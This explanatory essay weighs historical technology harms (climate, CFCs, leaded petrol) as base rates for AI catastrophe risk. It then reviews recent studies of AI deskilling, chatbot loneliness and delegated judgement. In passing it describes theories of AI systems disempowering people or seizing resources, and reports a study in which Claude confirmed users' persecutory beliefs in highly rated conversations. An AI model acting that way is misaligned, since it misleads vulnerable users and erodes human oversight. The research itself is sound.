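Climate science has a law that links the measured total of carbon emitted to the warming it causes. Nine of MacDougall and colleagues' models also simulated emitting the same 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon gradually, over a century, and reached very nearly the same temperature. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more carbon people can emit before warming reaches a given limit.

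AI has no equivalent of cumulative carbon emissions, which scientists can use to estimate warming. Analysts can measure the number of published models, computing power or the share of tasks that AI performs, but none of these has a known relationship to harm. A model's effect depends on who uses it, for what, and how well other people have prepared. So nobody can calculate how much more dependence on AI is safe, and a claim that society has passed a point of no return can't be checked the way a claim about warming can. Even in climate science, the relationship with emissions only predicts temperature, and estimates of deaths are far less certain.

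Software is also much faster to replace than a power station. A company can often switch AI suppliers within weeks, and developers retire models after a year or two, so lock-in to a particular model is weak and its faults need not persist for decades. This ease of switching is less reassuring about dependence on AI in general, just as a driver who can easily change makes of car may still be unable to get to work without a car.

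Carbon lock-in has weakened largely because solar panels and batteries became cheap enough to compete even with equipment people had already paid for. The alternative to AI labour is human labour, which doesn't get cheaper as more people use it. If AI keeps improving, the cost of returning to human work will rise, whereas the cost of giving up coal has fallen.

Dependence is not harmful in itself, however. Cities can't function without electricity or sewers, and few people regard that as a catastrophe. Carbon lock-in is harmful because burning coal is harmful. Dependence on AI would be harmful if the systems served people badly, or if people lost the power to change them, and the dispute over Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about whether either will happen. Someone who expects AI systems to remain reliable and under human control can accept all four of the pressures they describe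 and still see little danger.

Even so, some forms of dependence are easier to prevent than to reverse. The 188 billion tonnes of emissions from proposed power stations in Tong and colleagues' estimate could be avoided by not building the stations, without closing any working plant. A hospital that keeps training some doctors to work without AI spends a modest, predictable amount each year, whereas one that stops may need to restart the training after everyone who could teach it has retired.

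## How should slow harms and near-misses be counted in a base rate?

A forecaster estimating a base rate from the history of technology has to assign each case a number. No technology has caused human extinction, so that count is zero. Climate change, ozone depletion and leaded petrol are harder to count because each did great damage without coming close to killing everyone. A forecaster who scores them as either zero or a full failure must ignore the damage or equate it with extinction. Nuclear regulators, who have few meltdowns to count, use a better method and weight each incident by how close it came to disaster.

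### What a clean record implies

Surviving 24 technologies doesn't mean that the risk from the next one is zero, just as 24 safe trips don't make a driver immune to crashes. Forecasters allow for this by starting from a prior, an assumption about the rate before they look at any cases. A common choice, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, has the same effect as adding one imaginary case that was half a failure. If *k* of *n* technologies failed,

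estimated failure rate = (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

With no failures this becomes 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 2% for 24 technologies.

Freitas-Groff used this formula for his class of threatening inventions, which he counted in three ways. The number of inventions in each count can be worked out from his results. He also calculated how high the true rate would have to be for such a clean record to have less than a 1% chance.

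| What he counted | Inventions | Estimated risk over 50 years | Rate that the record nearly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Past inventions, if as many seemed threatening as do today | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The last column shows that a short clean record establishes little. For 24 technologies the equivalent figure is 17.5%, so the record is strong evidence against a one-in-four chance of extinction per technology but weak evidence against a one-in-twenty chance.

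Freitas-Groff warns that his definition of a threatening invention is subjective, and that the estimates depend heavily on the prior because nobody has observed a human extinction. The prior matters just as much for the 24 technologies. If the imaginary case were 1% of a failure instead of half, the estimate would be 0.04% instead of 2%. The 2% therefore comes almost entirely from an assumption the forecaster made before looking at any technology.

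### Counting a slow harm as a failure

Climate change counts against one, two or three of the 24 technologies, depending on how the analyst divides the blame. Counting one failure raises the estimated failure rate to 6%, and counting three raises it to 14%. Adding chemical engineering as a 25th technology, with CFCs as its failure, raises the 14% to 17%.

Once climate change counts as a failure, "failure" means something like "contributed to serious harm across the whole planet", which is much milder than extinction. It is defensible to say that about one in seven general-purpose technologies fails in this sense, but not that the next one has a 14% chance of killing everyone, since none of the three failures did. Even for the milder event, 14% overstates the evidence, because the formula assumes independent cases and all three failures added to the same stock of carbon dioxide.

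To get from the milder event to extinction, the forecaster needs another number:

chance of extinction = chance of a slow harm × chance that such a harm ends in extinction.

Multiplying a 6% chance of a slow harm by Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change gives 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. This covers only the risk from slow harms, and it depends on the second factor at least as much as on the first. Precursor analysis can estimate that second factor case by case.

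### How nuclear regulators count near-misses

In nuclear safety, a precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to disaster, so it can help in estimating how likely the whole path is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to analyse precursors systematically in 1979, after an expert review recommended that it learn more from operating experience. The commission looks for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong.

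Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses grid power and needs one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. Each generator has a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail, the operators still have a 90% chance of restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. Analysts draw such paths as an event tree that branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail, and add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

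Adding up the probabilities for all the precursors and dividing by the years that reactors operated gives an estimated rate of severe core damage. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that analysts first examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated one case of severe core damage per 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors, nearly twice as many per year, yet the estimate fell to one case per 6,250 years because the events had come less close to disaster. Sattison attributes this partly to more reliable systems and extra protective equipment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A count of precursors alone would have suggested that reactors were becoming more dangerous.

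A few events usually account for most of the risk. The programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Only 262 passed the 1 in a million threshold, and three of those, including the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, had more than a 1 in 10 chance of ending in core damage. Hunter (2025) found in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that two of the 74 precursors in the past decade made up about 65% of the total risk.

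The method has weaknesses even for reactors. The probabilities come from models, and Sattison advises against inferring long-term trends from the reports because the models and the selection of events changed often. Adding up precursors can also count the same danger twice if two of them are steps on a single path to an accident.

### Weighting the technologies

The same method can be applied to the 24 technologies. Let the disaster be the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and assume that climate change has a 10% chance of ending that way, that CFCs had a 5% chance, and that leaded petrol had a 0.1% chance. The other technologies get a weight of zero. Then

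(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.001) / 24 = 0.0063,

or about 0.6% for each technology. The climate weight supplies two-thirds of the total, much as the two largest precursors do in Hunter's figures. Removing leaded petrol altogether would change the result by less than 1%.

The weights are assumptions, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. One way to set the CFC weight is to multiply the chance that industry would have used bromine instead of chlorine by the chance that governments would then have acted too late. If those chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, the weight is 5%. Chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5 give 0.4%, and chances of 1 in 3 and 3 in 4 give 25%. All three weights are guesses, because nobody has failure statistics for industrial history like those engineers have for diesel generators.

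| Climate change | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Disaster | Estimate per technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.6% |
| 30% | 25% | 0.1% | A tenth of humanity dies | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.06% |
| 0.1% (Ord) | 0 | 0 | Existential catastrophe | 0.004% |

The estimate for a tenth of humanity varies nearly fortyfold. The last row is about 500 times lower than the 2% from the clean record, even though it counts climate change against technology and the clean record does not. This is because the 2% mostly reflects the half-failure in the prior, and the precursor method has no such prior. If a forecaster keeps the prior and adds the three assumed weights, the result is (0.151 + 0.5) / 25, or 2.6%, with the half-failure contributing more than all the real cases together.

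Leaving out the prior is also a strong assumption, because it means treating every technology without a listed harm as perfectly safe. Regulators can come close to justifying that assumption, since the law requires operators to report failures and inspectors work at every plant, but no one has searched the history of technology for harms as thoroughly. Biotechnology, for example, may deserve a weight for the 1977 influenza pandemic. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many researchers suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

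Nuclear technology matters more, but it is not among the 24. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that could have killed a large share of humanity. Adding nuclear technology to the list with an assumed weight of 20% would raise the estimate from 0.6% to 1.4%. The choice of which technologies count as "general-purpose" would then affect the estimate more than the evidence on CFCs and lead.

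Climate change also differs from CFCs and lead because it isn't over, so its weight is partly a forecast and not just an estimate of what might have happened. The NRC does something similar when a safety component has been out of order for months without an accident. It calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the whole time it lasted. For climate change, that period hasn't ended, and something else could still go wrong.

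The weight should also reflect the chance that people respond in time, just as the analysts allow for operators who repair a fault. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a reason to give CFCs a smaller weight, but not zero, because its success was not certain in advance.

### One technology or 350,000 chemicals

The estimate also depends on what counts as one case. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures in the official inventories of 19 countries and regions. If each is a separate trial, and none has caused extinction, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 700,000 per chemical, compared with 1 in 50 per technology.

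Counting by chemical or by technology gives about the same expected number of extinctions. If each of the next 350,000 chemicals carried an extinction risk of 1 in 700,000, the expected number would be about 0.5. It would also be about 0.5 if each of the next 24 technologies carried a risk of 1 in 50. The total comes from the prior in both calculations, and the choice of unit only changes how many cases it is divided among.

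The choice of unit matters a great deal for a forecast about artificial intelligence. AI counts as one new case if the unit is the technology, and as many thousands if the unit is the individual model. The technology seems the better unit for the safety-record argument, because a single model is no more a fair sample of AI than a single chemical is of chemistry.

Most of the 350,000 chemicals are also poor comparisons for CFCs or PCBs, because industry makes little of them or they break down quickly. Suppose, using a made-up number, that only 200 were both long-lived and released in large amounts, and that five of those did serious harm: CFCs, leaded petrol, DDT, PCBs and PFAS. The rate of serious harm would then be 2.5%, compared with 1 in 70,000 among all 350,000. Chemicals in general look much safer because a huge number of them never had the chance to do much damage. Early entries such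 as the water wheel lower the rate of harm in the list of 24 in the same way.

### Trials that have not finished

The harms of the seven substances from carbon dioxide to PFAS took between 24 and 145 years to detect. A technology that people have used widely for only 20 years has had less time than any of them, so its clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

A forecaster can count such a technology as a fraction of a trial. The fraction is the share of known harms that would have come to light by the same age. Taking rough dates for wide use:

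| Technology | Years of wide use | Lags that are no longer | Fraction of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 46 | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Lean production | 36 | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
| Internet | 31 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Biotechnology | 30 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Nanotechnology | 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

Together these five technologies count as 2.3 trials instead of five. The correction has little effect on the full list, where it cuts 24 trials to 21.3 and raises the clean-record estimate from 2.0% to 2.2%. It matters more if the forecaster uses only the eight technologies that have appeared since 1900, which are closer to AI in the speed and scale of their spread. The estimate then rises from 5.6% to 7.9%.

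Freitas-Groff's figures seem to include a cruder version of this correction. His broadest count covers about 91 inventions for the first ten years of an invention's life but only 81 for the first fifty, presumably because ten of them were not yet fifty years old.

The fractions are probably too high, because the seven lags come only from harms that people have already found. Any harm that takes 200 years to recognise is missing from the sample, so lags look shorter than they are. Even an old technology's trial can be unfinished. Steam engines have been in wide use for about two centuries, and nobody can yet give the final toll of the carbon dioxide they released.

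### Where the threshold falls

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt listed the events that killed the largest shares of humanity. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event that kills 10% should have about a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, or 5% over 25 years.

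Steinhardt notes that none of the many technologies to appear over the centuries has caused a catastrophe of this kind. He infers that a new technology's arrival alone cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate. This is the safety-record argument with a threshold of 1% of humanity instead of extinction. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because he thinks it shares features with epidemics and armies, such as the ability to copy itself and to coordinate.

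Air pollution from fossil fuels comes close to his threshold and may exceed it. Each main estimate of yearly deaths, multiplied by ten and divided by the world population in that year, gives the share of people killed in a decade.

| Estimate | Deaths in a decade (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Vohra and colleagues, 2012 | 102 | 1.4% |
| Vohra and colleagues, 2018 | 87 | 1.1% |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2019 | 51 | 0.7% |
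| Lancet Countdown, 2022 | 25 | 0.3% |
| McDuffie and colleagues, 2017 | 10.5 | 0.1% |

If the highest estimates are right, the claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe is false by Steinhardt's definition. The claim holds on the more moderate estimates, though Lelieveld's is below the threshold by less than a factor of two. Steinhardt also kept a longer list of 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity over any length of time, and every estimate in the table would qualify for it.

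Air pollution is on neither list because of where the data came from. Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He also checked technological disasters, but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller. A list of industrial accidents would include explosions and chemical leaks, but not early deaths from heart disease caused by air pollution.

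There is still a case for leaving out air pollution. It mostly shortens the lives of older people, whereas wars and famines also kill many children and young adults, so equal death counts overstate the similarity. Without the ten-year window, any common cause of death could also count as a catastrophe if it lasted long enough, because its total would eventually reach 1% of the number of people now alive. Fossil air pollution would reach that total in about 15 years at Lelieveld's rate and about 72 years at McDuffie's.

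However, the time limit excludes slow harms almost by definition, so a list that uses it cannot show that technology does not cause them.

Deaths in wars are also hard to attribute to technologies. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity in six years, and armies could not have fought on that scale without railways, aircraft and combustion engines. Steinhardt stresses that most catastrophes have several causes, but he doesn't count a technology as a cause if it only made a war deadlier. Precursor weights could include part of such a death toll, but how much to include would be another disputed judgement.

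### Survivors counting their own survival

Anyone who counts past technologies will find that none of them killed everyone, however dangerous they were, because an extinction would leave nobody to do the counting. This looks like survivorship bias, the error of judging a risky activity only by its survivors.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out the effect for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model a catastrophe has probability *P* of occurring, and if it occurs, people survive it with probability *Q*. The chance that a survivor finds the catastrophe in the past is

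*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Ćirković and colleagues take the chance of a catastrophe (*P*) as 0.5 and the chance that people survive it (*Q*) as 0.1. On 1,000 planets with these odds, the catastrophe strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of them. People are also alive on the 500 planets it missed, so only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors (9%) have the catastrophe in their history. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from past frequencies about events that would certainly kill everyone. If this applied to technology, the clean record would be worthless as evidence about extinction.

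*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the effect disappears once survivors use all their evidence. Thomas agrees that among people who have survived a long time, past frequencies tend to understate the danger. But long survival is itself evidence that the danger is low, because dangerous worlds seldom last. The two effects cancel out, so the historical frequency is a fair guide.

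Survival is evidence about how dangerous new technologies are, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses equally likely, that each new technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction or that each has a 0.1% chance. Humanity would have an 8% chance of surviving 24 technologies under the first hypothesis and a 98% chance under the second. If humanity survives all 24, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to about 8%.

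Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a planet where life is in no danger. She would exist whatever happened here, so her observations can't be skewed by survivorship bias. If she saw that the Earth had gone through a long history without a fatal eruption, she would conclude that such eruptions were rare. A person on Earth with the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise.

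This seems right, and many people who had accepted the anthropic shadow changed their minds. In the discussion of Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden found one way for a small shadow to remain. Some philosophers think that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who exist. If there are two inhabited planets, and each has either a 50% or a 10% risk of destruction in every period, this rule gives survivors of the first period a 38.5% probability that the risk is the higher one, compared with 36% under the ordinary calculation. Finnveden considers the rule unreasonable, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about precursor weights.

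Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, reasons from the anthropic shadow that humanity may live on an unusually fragile planet, where a catastrophe is overdue and a small push from human activity could set off runaway warming. If Thomas is right, the Earth's long habitable history is evidence against such fragility. It is still weak evidence about conditions the planet has never experienced, but that is a problem of extrapolation, not observer selection.

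Ćirković and colleagues focused on natural hazards partly because deep history contains little information about man-made ones. That limitation still applies. Billions of years of Earth's history show that the planet is rarely sterilised, but humanity has had only 24 general-purpose technologies, several of them a few decades old.

### Bostrom's urn and the role of luck

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the anthropic shadow, also argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that people should not take much comfort from the record so far. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, since inventors rarely know beforehand how harmful a technology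 will be, and nobody knows how to uninvent one.

One of Bostrom's black balls is a "worse global warming", in a world where the climate responds much more strongly to carbon dioxide, fossil fuels are even more plentiful and clean energy is harder to produce. Each person and company would gain by burning fuel and cause only a tiny part of the damage, but together they would ruin civilisation. The people in this world are the same as us, but their physics and geology are worse, and nobody understood that when steam engines came into use.

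The example matters because an analyst can assign weights in two ways. One is to take the physical facts as they turned out and ask how close people came to disaster. The other is to start from what people knew when they adopted the technology, which includes the chance that the facts would turn out worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of disaster is 5% in the actual climate and would be 80% in a very sensitive one, and that there was a 1 in 20 chance of a very sensitive climate. The weight is 5% on the first approach and about 9% on the second (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05).

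The second approach is better for forecasting because a person judging a new technology, like the early steam engineers, does not know how the physical facts will turn out. Surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe, and the weight given to a near-miss should likewise reflect the risk of disaster, even though none occurred.

It is difficult to judge how bad the facts might plausibly have been. Arrhenius's 1896 calculation put the warming from doubling carbon dioxide at 5 to 6 °C, and most later estimates have been lower. The Earth's past also limits how sensitive its climate can be, since an extremely sensitive climate would have varied far more. By the time emissions grew large, in the mid-twentieth century, a well-informed scientist could have given Bostrom's worst case a low probability. A stronger example of luck is that industry chose chlorine over bromine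 without knowing the effect on ozone.

The urn also makes the outcome depend only on the draw, but people can influence a ball's colour after drawing it. Government support for clean energy, for example, lightened what had looked like a dark grey ball. Bostrom accepts that better institutions could make some black balls survivable, and much of his paper discusses what those institutions would need to do. For a forecaster, this means giving less weight to harms that people have time to notice and correct, and more weight to harms that would leave no time to respond.

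## Is AI already doing slow, diffuse harm?

ChatGPT opened to the public four years ago, and each of the seven earlier harms, from carbon dioxide to PFAS, took at least 24 years to come to light. Researchers have already begun to look for slow harms from AI, and their results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Beginners seem to learn less when AI does the work for them. Experienced doctors may lose some skill, at least while they are using AI, and a small share of chatbot conversations could mislead people about their own lives. Nobody has shown that these effects are adding up to the damage across society that theories of slow AI catastrophe predict.

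### Two routes to a slow catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals can hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives each of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust one another enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

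Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they change the climate. The comparison fits the build-up better than the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, because fake videos, surveillance and unemployment don't add up to a single total as carbon dioxide does. The theory depends on how these harms worsen one another, which makes it closer to Kemp's argument that famine, migration and war could reinforce each other in a warmer world.

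Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh responds that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But connections also help with recovery. Companies in a few countries developed vaccines within a year and shipped them to most of the world, though very unequally. The story of 2040 describes a global catastrophe but doesn't show why the survivors could never rebuild.

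Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI replaces human work, a process they call gradual disempowerment, which could happen without a sudden shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. If AI replaces most human work, strikes will no longer threaten anyone, and people who earn less will have less say over what companies produce. Losing influence over one system could then reduce people's influence over the others.

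In the milder version of this theory, people stay comfortable while losing influence, and the economy grows quickly enough to hide the change. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction or something similar. Their theory is harder to test than Kasirzadeh's, because it could be true even when economic figures are good.

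No study has tested either theory as a whole. The available studies cover some parts, namely whether people lose skills, become emotionally dependent on chatbots, or let AI make their decisions.

### Doctors, programmers and lost skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill, or deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others, so researchers could see how the doctors performed without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4%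 of the 648 examinations they did unaided.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The share of men, who are more likely than women to have adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%. This should have raised the detection rate, but the rate fell. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors probably missed mostly small ones.

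*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
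|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the software was removed, neither group did significantly worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Another experiment found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when software is helping them, a habit that may fade once they stop using it. If so, the loss of skill is temporary, but doctors at a hospital that always uses the software would still be affected on any day the system failed.

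The Norwegian result is also less conclusive than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and all had gained practice in the meantime, which could hide a loss.

Trainees may even benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

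Randomised trials give clearer evidence about beginners. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial, run at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who could not, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasts.

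An earlier trial by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues in 2023 found no such loss among 69 children and teenagers learning to program. A week later, those who had used an AI code generator did about as well without it as those who had not used one.

In the largest trial of this kind, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary school mathematics students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints written with teachers' help, or only their textbooks. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Students with the hint version avoided most of this loss. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the tool does the work or helps the student do it, which schools can control more easily than employers can.

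### Companionship and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person at random to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but this may be because unhappy people talk to it more. The trial can't show what would have happened without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

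Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the chatbot had made no significant difference to people's social lives. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that over one week, people felt less lonely right after each chatbot session, by about as much as after talking to another person. An addictive painkiller can also bring relief after each use, so this finding is weak evidence about the effect of years of use.

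In the longest study to date, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people increased their use of social chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still cause both changes. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the study as exploratory.

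One-off surveys cannot establish whether AI use or the harm came first. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use or the other way round. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Young people with no friendships at all stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family.

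Over a few weeks, the average effect of chatbots seems to be close to zero, but a minority of users could still be harmed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few friends who turned to AI companions for emotional support. The sample was more than 1,000 users of one service, Character.AI, so it excludes people who tried an AI companion and gave it up. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10% thought chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% thought chatbots had made them more lonely, and 45% had noticed no change. People are poor judges of such effects, just as motorists were poor judges of how much lead was in their blood.

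### Letting AI decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were handing over their judgement to AI. They used versions of Anthropic's Claude model to rate 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next line. In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that they were being followed or persecuted.

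Sharma and colleagues found that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rates for handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were lower. Milder cases were more common, at around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. There were signs that users had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they regretted what they did in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

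The study can't show how many people are affected, because it rated single conversations and didn't follow users. If everyone had 300 conversations a year (an invented figure) and the severe cases fell at random, about a fifth of users would have at least one a year. If the severe cases all came from one user in 1,000, each of those people would have 228 a year. The first pattern would resemble leaded petrol, with a small dose for nearly everyone. The second would be a serious problem for a small group, and doctors and families might notice it.

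Deferring to AI does not always harm people, just as patients often do well to defer to a doctor. Sharma and colleagues note that sailors who forgot how to navigate by the stars lost little once they had GPS. Two of the researchers also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, and most of the others work at Anthropic. These ties may bias their judgement in opposite directions.

The most worrying finding is that users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to mislead them or take over their decisions. A developer that trains its models on those ratings could unintentionally reinforce the behaviour. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data cover only conversations that users chose to rate, and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

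### What a monitoring network would have to measure

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Elicitation suggests borrowing from the regulation of chemicals and radiation, which has followed four steps since a 1983 report by the US National Research Council. Scientists identify a hazard, work out how harm changes with dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine these into an estimate of risk.

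AI research has mostly reached the first step. The table lists what the second and third would need for each suspected harm.

| Suspected harm | Dose | Outcome | Who has data now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Share of a task that AI does | Performance on the same task without AI | A few medical registries |
| Emotional dependence | Hours of personal conversation | Loneliness and time with other people, over years | Survey researchers |
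| Delegated judgement | Decisions people adopt unchanged | Whether they later regret them | AI companies |
| Lost influence | Share of economic work that AI does | Workers' share of national income, and of the taxes a state relies on | National statistics offices |

Norway is unusually well placed to fill in the first row, because its national registry already records what each doctor finds in each colonoscopy. Few professions regularly test people without their tools. The last row is easier to fill in. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A sustained fall would therefore be an early sign that their theory was right, though globalisation or weaker unions could also cause one.

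The shape of the dose-response curve matters as much for AI as it did for lead. As an invented example, suppose a billion people have personal conversations with AI for 15 minutes a day and ten million do so for three hours. If harm begins only above an hour a day, only the ten million are harmed. If harm rises in proportion to use, as regulators assume for radiation, the light users suffer about 89% of the total, though hardly any of them would notice it. No study of chatbots has come close to distinguishing these two curves.

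Unlike a chemical, a chatbot can also change every few months, and Elicitation points out that a small adjustment to a model can alter how safe it is. A twenty-year study like those that revealed the harms of lead would mostly describe products that no longer exist. Researchers would have to measure features that persist across versions, such as how readily a model agrees with its user. AI companies already hold much of that information, as DuPont and 3M did with PFAS, and outsiders depend on them to publish it.

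Monitoring each sector separately would still miss the interactions between harms, which worry Kasirzadeh most. Without a known threshold for danger, the people running a monitoring network could also record every trend accurately and still not know when to raise the alarm.

### Who is still unexposed?

More than a billion people use AI, but most of humanity does not. Verasight found that 40% of Americans had never interacted with a chatbot, and Gallup found that nearly half of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. Unexposed people are therefore much easier to find than people without PFOS in their blood were in the 1990s. But they differ from users in age, income and attitudes to technology, so comparing the two groups could make AI look harmful or helpful for reasons unrelated to AI.

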